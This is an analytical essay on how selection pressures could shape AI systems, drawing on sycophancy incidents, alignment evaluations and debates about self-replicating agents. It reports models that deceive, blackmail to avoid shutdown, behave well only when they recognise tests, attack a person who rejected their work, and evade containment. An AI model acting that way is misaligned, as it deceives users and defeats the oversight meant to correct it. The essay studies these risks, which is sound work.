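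In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel with either a sycophantic chatbot or one instructed to treat their conduct as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again, but they were 10 per cent less willing to repair the quarrel. Many people would avoid the critical chatbot even if they had no particular taste for flattery, so the neutral version used by Ibrahim and colleagues is a fairer comparison.

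### GPT-4o's withdrawal, return and retirement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

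A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to block future releases over problems with, for example, deception or personality, even if trials with users went well.

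Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, and some wanted the old model back. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported complaints about the new model's colder manner, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. In posts reproduced by ASCII.jp, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. He let subscribers go back to it and said that OpenAI would consider their usage in deciding how long to keep it.

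OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate its appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. It could also be a lot of people. ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, and 0.1 per cent of that is half a million.

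The people who protested in August told OpenAI that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to the new model. They were not asking for the April update, which had been gone for months. Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in practice, but the protest is only indirect evidence of demand for flattery.

Even so, agreeableness was under pressure in both directions. Ratings, user trials and cancelled subscriptions favoured it, while expert testers and OpenAI's concern about harm worked against it. Whether the sycophantic version counted as a success also depended on the date. By 26 April it had done well in a trial and been fully released, but by the end of 29 April it had been withdrawn. OpenAI could withdraw it because the company controlled every copy that ChatGPT used.

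Whether GPT-4o had successors in ChatGPT depends on whether we count its weights or its design. ChatGPT no longer uses its weights, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers could still build on the model. But its manner carried over into later models. OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and let users choose a friendly tone.

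### Competition to behave well

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all press for AI systems that are obedient, helpful and cooperative. He thinks they have succeeded to the point of making AI annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. Sycophancy therefore serves as evidence for both sides. Boudry takes it to show that people have tamed AI, while Hendrycks sees it as a way of appearing useful at the user's expense, and both can be true of the same chatbot.

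Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that developers are only the first to select among AI systems. Even if developers choose docile models, platforms may later favour the ones that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that this differs from blind evolution because people would be breeding harmful systems for profit, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but if platforms buy more of the systems that keep users hooked, that trait has a positive covariance with adoption regardless of who wanted it.

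Boudry also thinks that deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. Retraining is not selection, though, and neither practice shows whether customers would have bought the deceptive model.

Boudry cites Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) as evidence that models have improved. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better tools for making them behave. He relies mainly on Petri, an AI auditor that puts a model in realistic situations and tries to elicit deception, sabotage or flattery. Another model then scores the conversation. Scores for misbehaviour fell substantially during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but Rinehart makes an exception of Elon Musk's xAI.

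Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that several earlier models had worried him, including one that cheated on coding tests and another that lied a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Leike credits simple changes to training. Anthropic added examples and rewards aimed at one group of failures, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and the rate of these failures in its tests fell to essentially zero.

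This is good evidence that laboratories can train against bad behaviour and often want to. It is weaker evidence that competition made them do it, since xAI faced the same competition. The evidence also includes no sales figures, so we can't tell whether customers preferred the models with better scores. A company might improve its scores out of conviction or fear of regulators, even if its customers were indifferent.

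### What the tests select for

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) notes that releasing only models with good scores favours any system that meets the criteria, including one that behaves well only when someone is watching. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are honest, 30 deceive people openly, and 10 deceive people only when they think nobody is testing them. Removing the 30 open deceivers with a test reduces the share of deceptive models from 40 per cent to 14 per cent (10 in 70), but raises the share of hidden deceivers from 10 per cent to 14 per cent. The measured rate of deception is then zero, even though 10 deceptive models remain.

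How much this matters depends on how often models recognise tests and what they do about it. Recognition is common. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The rate was highest in scenarios about behaviour such as resisting shutdown. This may be hard to avoid, because testers want to know how models behave in high-stakes situations where people don't yet use them, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

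The evidence on how models behave when they know they are being tested is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and that the final model was less suspicious and better behaved. He concludes that awareness of tests explains only a minor part of the improvement, though he can't speak for other companies' models.

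Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Boudry thinks a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will often just continue the story. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during a security test. The UK's AI Security Institute said afterwards that the test conditions did not reflect the model's commercial use, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

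The improvement Rinehart describes is therefore probably real, at least for Claude, but its size outside the tests is uncertain, and the problem was not over. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for similar failures in simulations with models from six developers and published what it found. It also described a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer rejected an OpenClaw agent's contribution to a software project and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind.

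### How to measure the covariance

AI companies could collect the missing figures. OpenAI already tries out new versions on small groups of users, and a longer trial of this kind could estimate the covariance between a harmful trait and adoption. The company would need several versions of one model that differed in a single trait, such as how often they claim to have finished work that they haven't. It would randomly assign customers to these versions and record over many months who stayed, left or bought more. It should measure the trait in samples of real use, where a model is less likely to classify the situation as a test.

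Suppose three versions make false claims in 1, 3 and 5 per cent of jobs, and over a year their customer numbers grow by 4, 6 and 2 per cent respectively. The covariance between false claims and growth is slightly negative, so the average rate of false claims would fall at first. But the middle version is growing fastest, and if nothing else changed it would eventually have almost all the customers. The company would need to publish the result for each version, because the covariance alone would not show this.

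A trial among customers would miss penalties that hit every copy at once, such as a court order or a forced withdrawal. To estimate those, researchers would need many companies' records of which models they withdrew, when and why. Even a rare penalty can cancel a trait's advantage. If a trait brings in 2 per cent more customers each month but carries a 2 per cent monthly risk that the company has to withdraw the model, the expected gain is slightly below zero, since 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996. A one-month trial would show the extra customers but would have a 98 per cent chance of ending before any withdrawal happened.

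## How many generations selection needs

A forecaster who knows that a trait helps AI systems spread still doesn't know how soon it will be common. Hendrycks argues that this depends on the number of generations, not years. A human generation takes decades, but he thinks several AI generations could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. Over 80 years, a million generations would mean one every 42 minutes, and a billion one every two and a half seconds.

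### From 1 per cent to 99 per cent

Suppose a variant leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rival in every generation. Its odds, meaning the number of its copies for each copy of the rival, then grow by a factor of 1.1 each time. A variant that makes up 1 per cent of the population has odds of 1 to 99, and at 99 per cent its odds are 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds have to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations this takes is

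*t* = ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the same calculation for other advantages.

| Advantage per generation | Generations needed | At one every six months | At one a day | At one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 924 | 462 years | 2.5 years | 38 days |
| 10% | 96 | 48 years | 3 months | 4 days |
| 50% | 23 | 11 years | 23 days | 23 hours |
| 100% | 13 | 7 years | 13 days | 13 hours |

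Starting from a much smaller share delays a variant relatively little. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage that starts at one in a million needs 193 generations to reach 99 per cent of the population, about twice as many as one that starts at 1 per cent. The early stages are easy to overlook because the variant is still uncommon. Starting from 1 per cent, it has only 9 per cent of the population after 24 generations, a quarter of the time it needs to reach 99 per cent.

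The same advantage can take 48 years or four days to have its effect, so Hendrycks is right that a forecast in years means little until we know how long a generation lasts.

### What counts as a generation

An AI generation is one round of copying in which some variants leave more successors than others. It lasts from when a system starts work until its performance has affected how many successors it gets.

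A generation of selection often takes much longer than changing or copying a program. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. If every system edits itself and none spreads at the expense of another, thousands of edits produce no generations of selection. He also writes that web browsers evolve weekly, as their makers patch bugs. But selection among browsers happened only as users switched, which took years.

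For leading models, the obvious candidate for a generation is a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. The Claude models that Jan Leike compared came out in May, September and November of that year. These gaps range from one to four months, so 96 releases would take between 8 and 32 years. Selection would probably take even longer, because a new release usually replaces its predecessor whether or not it has beaten anything. Selection among companies' models requires customers to move from one company to another, which may take several releases. Selection can be faster inside a company, where developers may compare many candidates before they release one.

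Fine-tuned derivatives appear much more often than new leading models, but their lineages are short. In an IBM family of 147 models spanning five generations, Laufer and colleagues found that the original model had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own at the time of data collection. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes just 7 per cent of model downloads on Hugging Face to systems that went through two or more rounds of derivation. A variant that leaves 10 per cent more successors than its rival in each generation grows from 1 per cent of the population to 1.6 per cent in five generations. To reach 99 per cent in that time, it would have to leave more than six times as many successors as its rival in each generation.

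Differences that large may well occur. One of the two fertile IBM derivatives had many more descendants than the other. Short lineages therefore don't rule out a sudden hit, but they leave little time for a small advantage to build up. (Laufer and colleagues also found that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A variant's share follows the same curve under steady selection. So does the adoption of almost any product that people hear about from one another, so the curve is no evidence that selection caused the growth.)

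Agents could have the shortest generations, since the text files that define an agent take about a second to send. But if a customer reviews an agent's work at the end of each month and decides whether to order more like it, a generation lasts a month and 96 of them take eight years. If an agent paid for its own computing, a generation would last as long as it took the agent to earn the price of another server.

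Automated searches are quicker. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that Boudry discusses, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it on programming problems. Each round takes about as long as the writing and testing. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so generations can be short without anyone giving up control of the process.

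### Luck, changing conditions and slow feedback

Most new variants start as a single copy, and a single copy can easily disappear by chance. Suppose ordinary agents leave one successor each on average, agents of the new variant leave 1.1, and the actual numbers vary randomly around those averages. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its successors do. If the number of successors follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance *q* that a lineage dies out satisfies

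*q* = e^(−1.1(1 − *q*))

which gives *q* = 0.82. So about four in five such variants vanish despite their advantage. If the variant starts with ten copies, the chance that all ten lineages die out is 14 per cent, and with a hundred it is negligible. A company that launches thousands of agents at once can ignore this problem, but a hobbyist who edits one prompt can't. Losses are also rarer in a growing market, where even ordinary agents leave more than one successor.

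Conditions may also change before selection has finished. Suppose customers favour a reckless agent by a factor of 1.1 in three rounds out of four, and favour its cautious rival by the same factor in the fourth. The fourth round cancels one of the other three, so the reckless agent needs 193 generations instead of 96. If customers favour each agent in alternate rounds, neither gains in the long run. Such reversals are much more likely when generations are slow. Forty-eight years is longer than the World Wide Web has existed, and there is little reason to expect the same kind of agent to stay in demand for that long. If selection took only four days, customers and lawmakers would have little time to react.

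Selection also needs feedback. Suppose two coding agents succeed in 50 and 55 per cent of their jobs. If customers order one more copy after each success, the better agent leaves 10 per cent more copies, and it will need the 96 generations. A company that gives each agent 1,500 test jobs and keeps the one with the higher score will pick the better agent in a single round 99.7 per cent of the time. At ten minutes a job, that round takes about ten days if each agent does its jobs one at a time, or ten minutes if the company runs them all at once.

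More computers can't speed up some of the results that selection depends on. If accounting agents are copied every hour but their mistakes come to light only in a yearly audit, a generation of selection for accuracy lasts a year. The 8,760 rounds of copying before the first audit would favour accurate agents over inaccurate ones only by accident.

The same agents can therefore have short generations for one trait and long ones for another. Customers judge within minutes whether an agent appears useful, so selection for appearing useful could act much faster than selection against being harmful. This supports Hendrycks's side better than the speed of copying does, because it explains why the harmful trait might spread before it is penalized.

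### One trait or a whole character

The figure of 96 generations is for a single variant that already exists, but a complex trait may need many changes. Twenty changes, one after another and each with a 10 per cent advantage, would take about 1,900 generations even if every new variant appeared as soon as it was needed. That is more than 900 years at one generation every six months, or about 80 days at one an hour.

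Boudry thinks a desire for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from "thousands of generations of blind selection". Given the arithmetic, thousands is a reasonable guess for a trait that selection builds from nothing. But language models start with what they learned from people, who deceive, and Boudry argues that this is why they readily produce deceptive text in some situations. Selection would then only have to spread the prompts or fine-tuned versions that bring out the deception, which might take one step instead of twenty. It is much less clear whether selection could bring out a lasting drive for dominance in the same way.

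He also contrasts AI with the coronavirus behind Covid-19, whose ancestors had adapted to spreading between animals for hundreds of millions of years. By Hendrycks's standard, only the number of generations matters, not the number of years. Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that companies disclose too little, and progress may accelerate itself too strongly, for anyone to be confident about timing. This caution is sensible and applies equally to their own warning that evolvable AI may arrive soon.

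### Selection against redesign and correction

The developer of a closed model can change it without waiting for one variant to replace another. OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o over two days and withdrew it about four days after the release finished, roughly the time 96 hourly generations take. Redesign can therefore introduce a bad trait as quickly as it removes one, even when selection is slow.

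Where developers can reach only some copies at a time, the outcome may depend on how long a generation lasts. If the reckless agents from the earlier example have a 10 per cent advantage, retraining eliminates them if developers correct more than one reckless copy in eleven per generation. Correcting 10 per cent a month is just enough if a generation lasts a month. If a generation lasts a day, the same monthly rate corrects only about 0.35 per cent per generation, and the reckless share settles at 96 per cent.

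The example assumes that recklessness brings the same advantage in a daily round as in a monthly one, which may not be true if feedback is slow. It also assumes that correction stays at a human pace, but AI systems could do the checking and retraining too, and Boudry expects well-behaved systems to help track down any that escape. He compares this to the contest between computer viruses and security software, in which a new virus has an advantage until defenders update their protection. That contest has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, which is some evidence that defenders can keep up. But most computer viruses copy themselves with almost no variation, as Boudry and Friederich note, so defenders haven't faced many fast-evolving opponents.

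People also have to find a fault before they can correct it. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. The 1,500 test jobs that easily distinguished the two coding agents would have an 86 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears, on average, once in 10,000 jobs.

### Ready-made components

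Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have another reason to expect AI to evolve far faster than living things. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that AI systems will inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". Open Forum explains that a language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself. The Brighter Side of News reports that the three compare this to cancer, which can reuse developmental programs already in the body's genome.

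Downloading a useful function could take far fewer generations than waiting for it to arise by accident. If a useful change arises in one copy in a million, and agents make 10,000 copies per generation, the change will appear about once in 100 generations. Since about four in five new variants die out by chance, the average wait for one that lasts is roughly 570 generations. An agent that can download the same function needs to find it only once.

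The function could also spread faster. If half the agents without it install it in each generation, it goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in seven generations instead of 96. These reductions apply only to separable parts, such as a program for renting servers, and only if the part works in its new setting.

Boudry and Friederich would call this design, whether the designers are human engineers or AI systems improving themselves. They accept that Lewontin's conditions can still hold when variation is guided, so the disagreement is about what a forecaster can infer. A forecaster who expects AI to change as quickly as design allows, and also to become selfish as it might under blind selection, has to show how the two processes would combine.

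Selection and an agent's ability to design its own improvements could combine if the agent were already trying to replicate. An agent that searches the internet for code to help it survive must have some reason to do so, perhaps an instruction from its owner to keep itself running. Fast, directed evolution doesn't explain where that aim came from, but the aim might need to arise only once, through an accident or a malicious user. If nobody controlled copying, agents with that aim could leave more successors, and their ability to design improvements would speed up their spread.

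Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their development to a process as clumsy as blind selection. They may be right about how each system would plan its own development, but it does not follow that a population of competing systems would escape selection. Managers plan their companies' products carefully, and competition still affects which companies grow.

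## Human breeding, uncontrolled copying and central control

The arithmetic of selection over generations is the same whether people or circumstances do the selecting, but the trait that spreads may be very different. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeding. He described methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a particular kind of animal, and unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. He then turned to wild nature, where nobody chooses.

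Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is crucial to what selection produces.

### Domesticated and feral

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard dogs are domesticated and wolves are not, although both meet Lewontin's conditions. House cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated animal that escapes and breeds outside human control becomes feral. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw, even when an algorithm inside the laboratory does some of the selecting.

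They warn that something domesticated can still be dangerous, as fighting dogs show. If an army kept only its most lethal AI systems, those systems would be domesticated in this sense, because people would control all the copying.

Boudry and Friederich would expect the dangers Hendrycks describes if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. They conclude that people must always keep control of copying. Even systems that escaped human control might direct their own evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* traces this idea to a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves.

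A feral population starts with the traits that breeding gave it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can make a species less able to thrive in nature, but that many have returned to the wild. An AI system that escaped would likewise start with the behavior its developers had trained into it, and probably with a need for expensive computers. Whether those traits lasted would depend on how heritable they were and how many generations passed, so they could delay a dangerous outcome without preventing it.

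### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different terms. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which AI systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves or one another without human permission, and whatever spreads counts as successful.

Their examples of the ecosystem scenario include Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It is full of short programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, and copying errors supplied the variation. Parasites soon appeared. These programs were too short to copy themselves, so they used a neighbour's copying instructions. According to Boudry, such digital worlds have also produced parasites of parasites, deception and arms races.

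Tierra's parasites are a clear case of a selfish trait. No one intended them, and they spread at their hosts' expense without needing intelligence. But every program in Tierra descended from one that Ray had written to copy itself, in an environment where only copying mattered. Tierra is therefore good evidence about what happens once programs copy themselves, but none about how likely language models are to start.

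In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, people choose the criteria. A coding agent's chance of having successors depends largely on its scores on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Because the agents are themselves programs, an agent that becomes better at coding may also become better at producing the next version. Müller and colleagues think that techniques of this kind are edging closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that none of these agents reproduces in the wild. He quotes the chatbot Claude, which compared the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria under antibiotic pressure.

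Boudry is right about who controls the copying, but a laboratory that controls every copy can still breed a system it does not want if its test is bad. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* proves a version of this for a mathematical model in which agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, the agents' scores keep rising while their behaviour settles on something other than what people intended. Generating more variants only makes this happen sooner. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

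### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* came out in April 2026 and included objections to Boudry and Friederich. Boudry answered with a commentary condensed from his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied on 2 July.

They objected that the comparison with animal breeding presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model or an agent's text files, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. The three thought this looked more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answered that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds through their decisions, many of them unconscious, without a central programme. He added that people with different tastes will breed in different directions, so a single type of AI is less likely to dominate everywhere.

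Users' opposing preferences can cancel out, but the preferences they share still affect which agents spread. If half of all users want talkative agents and half want terse ones, neither trait takes over. But if everyone wants agents that are cheap and don't keep interrupting with questions, low cost and a reluctance to ask questions spread in both groups. An agent that seldom asks questions also seldom asks permission. A forecaster should therefore look for preferences that almost all selectors share, including those with side effects that nobody wants.

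Müller and colleagues also argued that breeders have had an easy task because they selected for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of stalks, which do not help an animal or plant escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. That trait lets people control other species, and it could help an AI system escape human control.

Boudry replied that chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. This shows that skill alone doesn't erode control. But a chess program can't write software, persuade its operator or notice that it is being tested, so the example is weak evidence about selection for a general ability that includes getting around people. His stronger argument is that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. A system that could escape but never tried would remain under control, so Müller and colleagues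 need a reason to expect that some systems will try.

Selecting for one trait can also change another, which breeders call a correlated response. If every ten-point gain in usefulness tended to come with a two-point loss in willingness to accept correction, a developer who selected only for usefulness would gradually breed systems that resisted correction.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a correlated response in language models. Each population had 20 agents running on the same model and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. Agents began with 1,000 units, and the researchers replaced those that went bankrupt with altered copies of the most profitable ones.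 In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid one unit for each token, or small piece of text, that they wrote.

Averaged over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market with fines. In the market that charged for text, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent as the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Nobody had selected for wrong answers, but the model usually had to write out its working to get the sums right, so prompts that forbade working saved money and lowered accuracy. The agents could not have planned this, because they didn't know the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds. An agent in this market broke even at 100 tokens per answer, so the average agent was still losing money in the final round and was still under pressure to write less.

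In a third set of runs, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be chance, but it suggests that the rewriting tended to make prompts more careful even without selection. If so, part of the improvement in the market with fines came from transmission change, and selection in the other market was strong enough to overcome that change.

The agents in that other market prospered by taking money for useless answers, so their trait was selfish even though the researchers controlled all the copying. The market was artificial because customers always paid, even for wrong sums. The result therefore applies best to work that people can't or don't check. It also concerns accuracy rather than resistance to control, and neither side in PNAS estimates how closely usefulness and resistance to control go together.

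Müller and colleagues stressed in their reply to Boudry that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders did the same for millennia without understanding the underlying genetics. He admits that this carries some risk. A breeder who misjudges one dog mainly endangers the people near it, whereas a developer who misjudges a model may put the same fault into every copy. A fault too rare for testers to find could still appear daily in a system that does a hundred million jobs a day.

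The reply also describes a route from breeding to uncontrolled copying. Deception, whether evolved or trained, gives an AI system leverage over people, and with that leverage it could gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry objects that language models only appear to deceive, since they have no interests of their own. That may not matter to the person deceived, because someone who believes a false message and hands over a password gives away the same access whatever produced the message.

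Much of the reply rests on the precautionary principle, as formulated for environmental policy in the 1992 Rio Declaration: a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the three want policy to address the worst outcomes. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames misplaced caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides can agree on a ban while disagreeing about the forecast, because a rule for acting under uncertainty doesn't make the feared event more likely.

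The exchange ended with a dispute over a comparison with Covid-19. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". They explained in their reply that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans from animals, and could have restricted those routes by regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and thinks it will be equally hard to foresee which feral AI systems might cause trouble. If he is right, bans are harder to design and the absence of an obvious route is less reassuring.

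### Containment that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect containment will select for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this would make feral AI systems very hard to eradicate.

Suppose 1,000 escaped agents are copying themselves. Without containment, 990 of them are easy to detect and would leave 1.5 copies each per round, while the other ten are evasive and would leave only 1.3, because evasion uses resources. The evasive agents' share of the population would then shrink. But if defenders remove 40 per cent of the easily detected copies and only 10 per cent of the evasive ones, easily detected agents leave 0.9 copies each and evasive agents leave 1.17.

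The total falls for sixteen rounds, to about 307, by which time 40 per cent of the agents are evasive. Anyone who looked only at the total during those rounds would think the containment was working. The total then climbs, passing its starting level in round 30, when 96 per cent of the agents are evasive.

Yet containment need not be perfect. If the defenders removed 40 per cent of both types each round, evasive agents would leave only 0.78 copies each and the whole population would die out. To succeed, defenders have to keep every variant's average number of successors below one. A new variant could still defeat them, but there are fewer chances for one to arise as the population shrinks.

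Boudry doubts that even a lasting population of feral AI systems would mean the end of the world, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that many parasites need living hosts. An AI system that needed people to run its power stations would also have reason to spare them, or at least would not last long if it didn't. Researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argue instead that AI systems and people compete for some of the same resources, so efficient replicators would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Which comparison fits better depends on how long self-copying systems would need human labour.

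### Rana and Singh's thresholds

In a letter of 10 July, Rana and Singh set out what their proposed evolvability risk assessment would check. It covers at least five properties:

- The system can replicate or create new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist in later versions.
- Something can vary those parts, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning them.
- Rewards, sales, survival or some other pressure selects among the variants.
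- The system has access to its surroundings, for instance through a browser or cloud computing.

Many ordinary products could have four of these properties. A company's sales agent might keep notes, revise its own instructions, face replacement if it sold too little, and use a browser, while people still decided whether to make another one. Copying without permission separates the ecosystem scenario from breeding, and several of Rana and Singh's release conditions concern it. They would bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require every variant to carry a revocable signature. Developers would also have to test in advance that a system shuts down when told to, even in unfamiliar conditions.

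These conditions are prohibitions more than measured thresholds, since Rana and Singh don't say how much heritability or variation would be too much. They also propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of descent for prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, which could help to fill this gap. Combined with tests of behaviour, the records would show which variants left successors and how closely the successors resembled them. Putting numbers into the Price equation requires both kinds of information.

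### Degrees of control

Central control can be strong or weak, and the forecast changes with it.

| Who controls copying | What tends to spread | What could stop a harmful trait |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Whatever that developer's tests and preferences reward | The developer notices the trait and decides to remove it |
| Several competing developers | Whatever brings customers, investment or military success | Customers punish the trait, or a law or agreement binds every developer |
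| Many independent users | Different traits in different groups, and whatever nearly all users reward | Users reject the trait one by one |
| Nobody | Whatever gets itself copied, including parasitism and evasion | Computing runs short, or defenders remove every variant faster than it spreads |

Developers who act together belong in the top row. Bostrom's singleton is an extreme case because it would have no rivals. When there is a single decision-maker, forecasting AI largely means forecasting what that decision-maker wants and can detect.

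Competition can leave no one in control of the outcome even when each company controls its own systems. Suppose two companies sell agents that ask permission before they spend money. If both keep this rule, each earns 100. If one drops it, its faster agents attract customers, and it earns 120 while its rival earns 70. If both drop it, neither gains customers from the other, accidents become more common, and each earns 90. A company earns more by dropping the rule whatever its rival does, so both deliberately drop it. Each then earns less than if both had kept the rule, but neither company could secure that outcome alone.

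Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results nobody intended, but they deny that ruthless competition amounts to blind selection. The example partly supports their view. Each company controls its own agents, so a regulator could fine it 25 for dropping the rule. If its rival kept the rule, a company would then earn 95 by dropping it and 100 by keeping it. If its rival dropped the rule, the company would earn 65 by dropping it too and 70 by keeping it. Both companies would therefore keep the rule. If the agents copied themselves and had no owner, the regulator would have nobody to fine.

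Hendrycks is right that, without the fine, the companies' deliberate choices can move AI in a direction they dislike. How often this happens depends on the payoffs. If customers disliked unauthorised spending so much that a company earned only 95 by dropping the rule alone, neither company would have a reason to drop it first.

With many independent users, the extremes matter more than the average. If one user in 10,000 breeds agents for fraud, ten million users include a thousand such breeders, even if the average agent is becoming more honest. One of them, or a careless hobbyist, might release an agent that copies itself, and Boudry thinks it plausible that somebody eventually will, by accident or on purpose. The most dangerous scenario therefore doesn't require society as a whole to give up control.

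### Who copies AI systems now

The owners of closed models decide how many copies to run and can shut them all down. Nobody can do either with an open-weight model after its release, so open-weight models fall under the case of many independent users.

Agents made of text files may fall between uncontrolled copying and central control, since people can copy the files freely but many of the agents depend on a closed model. *Personality self-replicators* describes a project that promised to let agents replicate across a network without central gatekeepers. The essay calls the project a likely cryptocurrency scam, but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

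Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that some AI models have copied themselves to other computers without human help in laboratory tests. Experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks. Müller and colleagues accept that the ability to self-copy did not evolve, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

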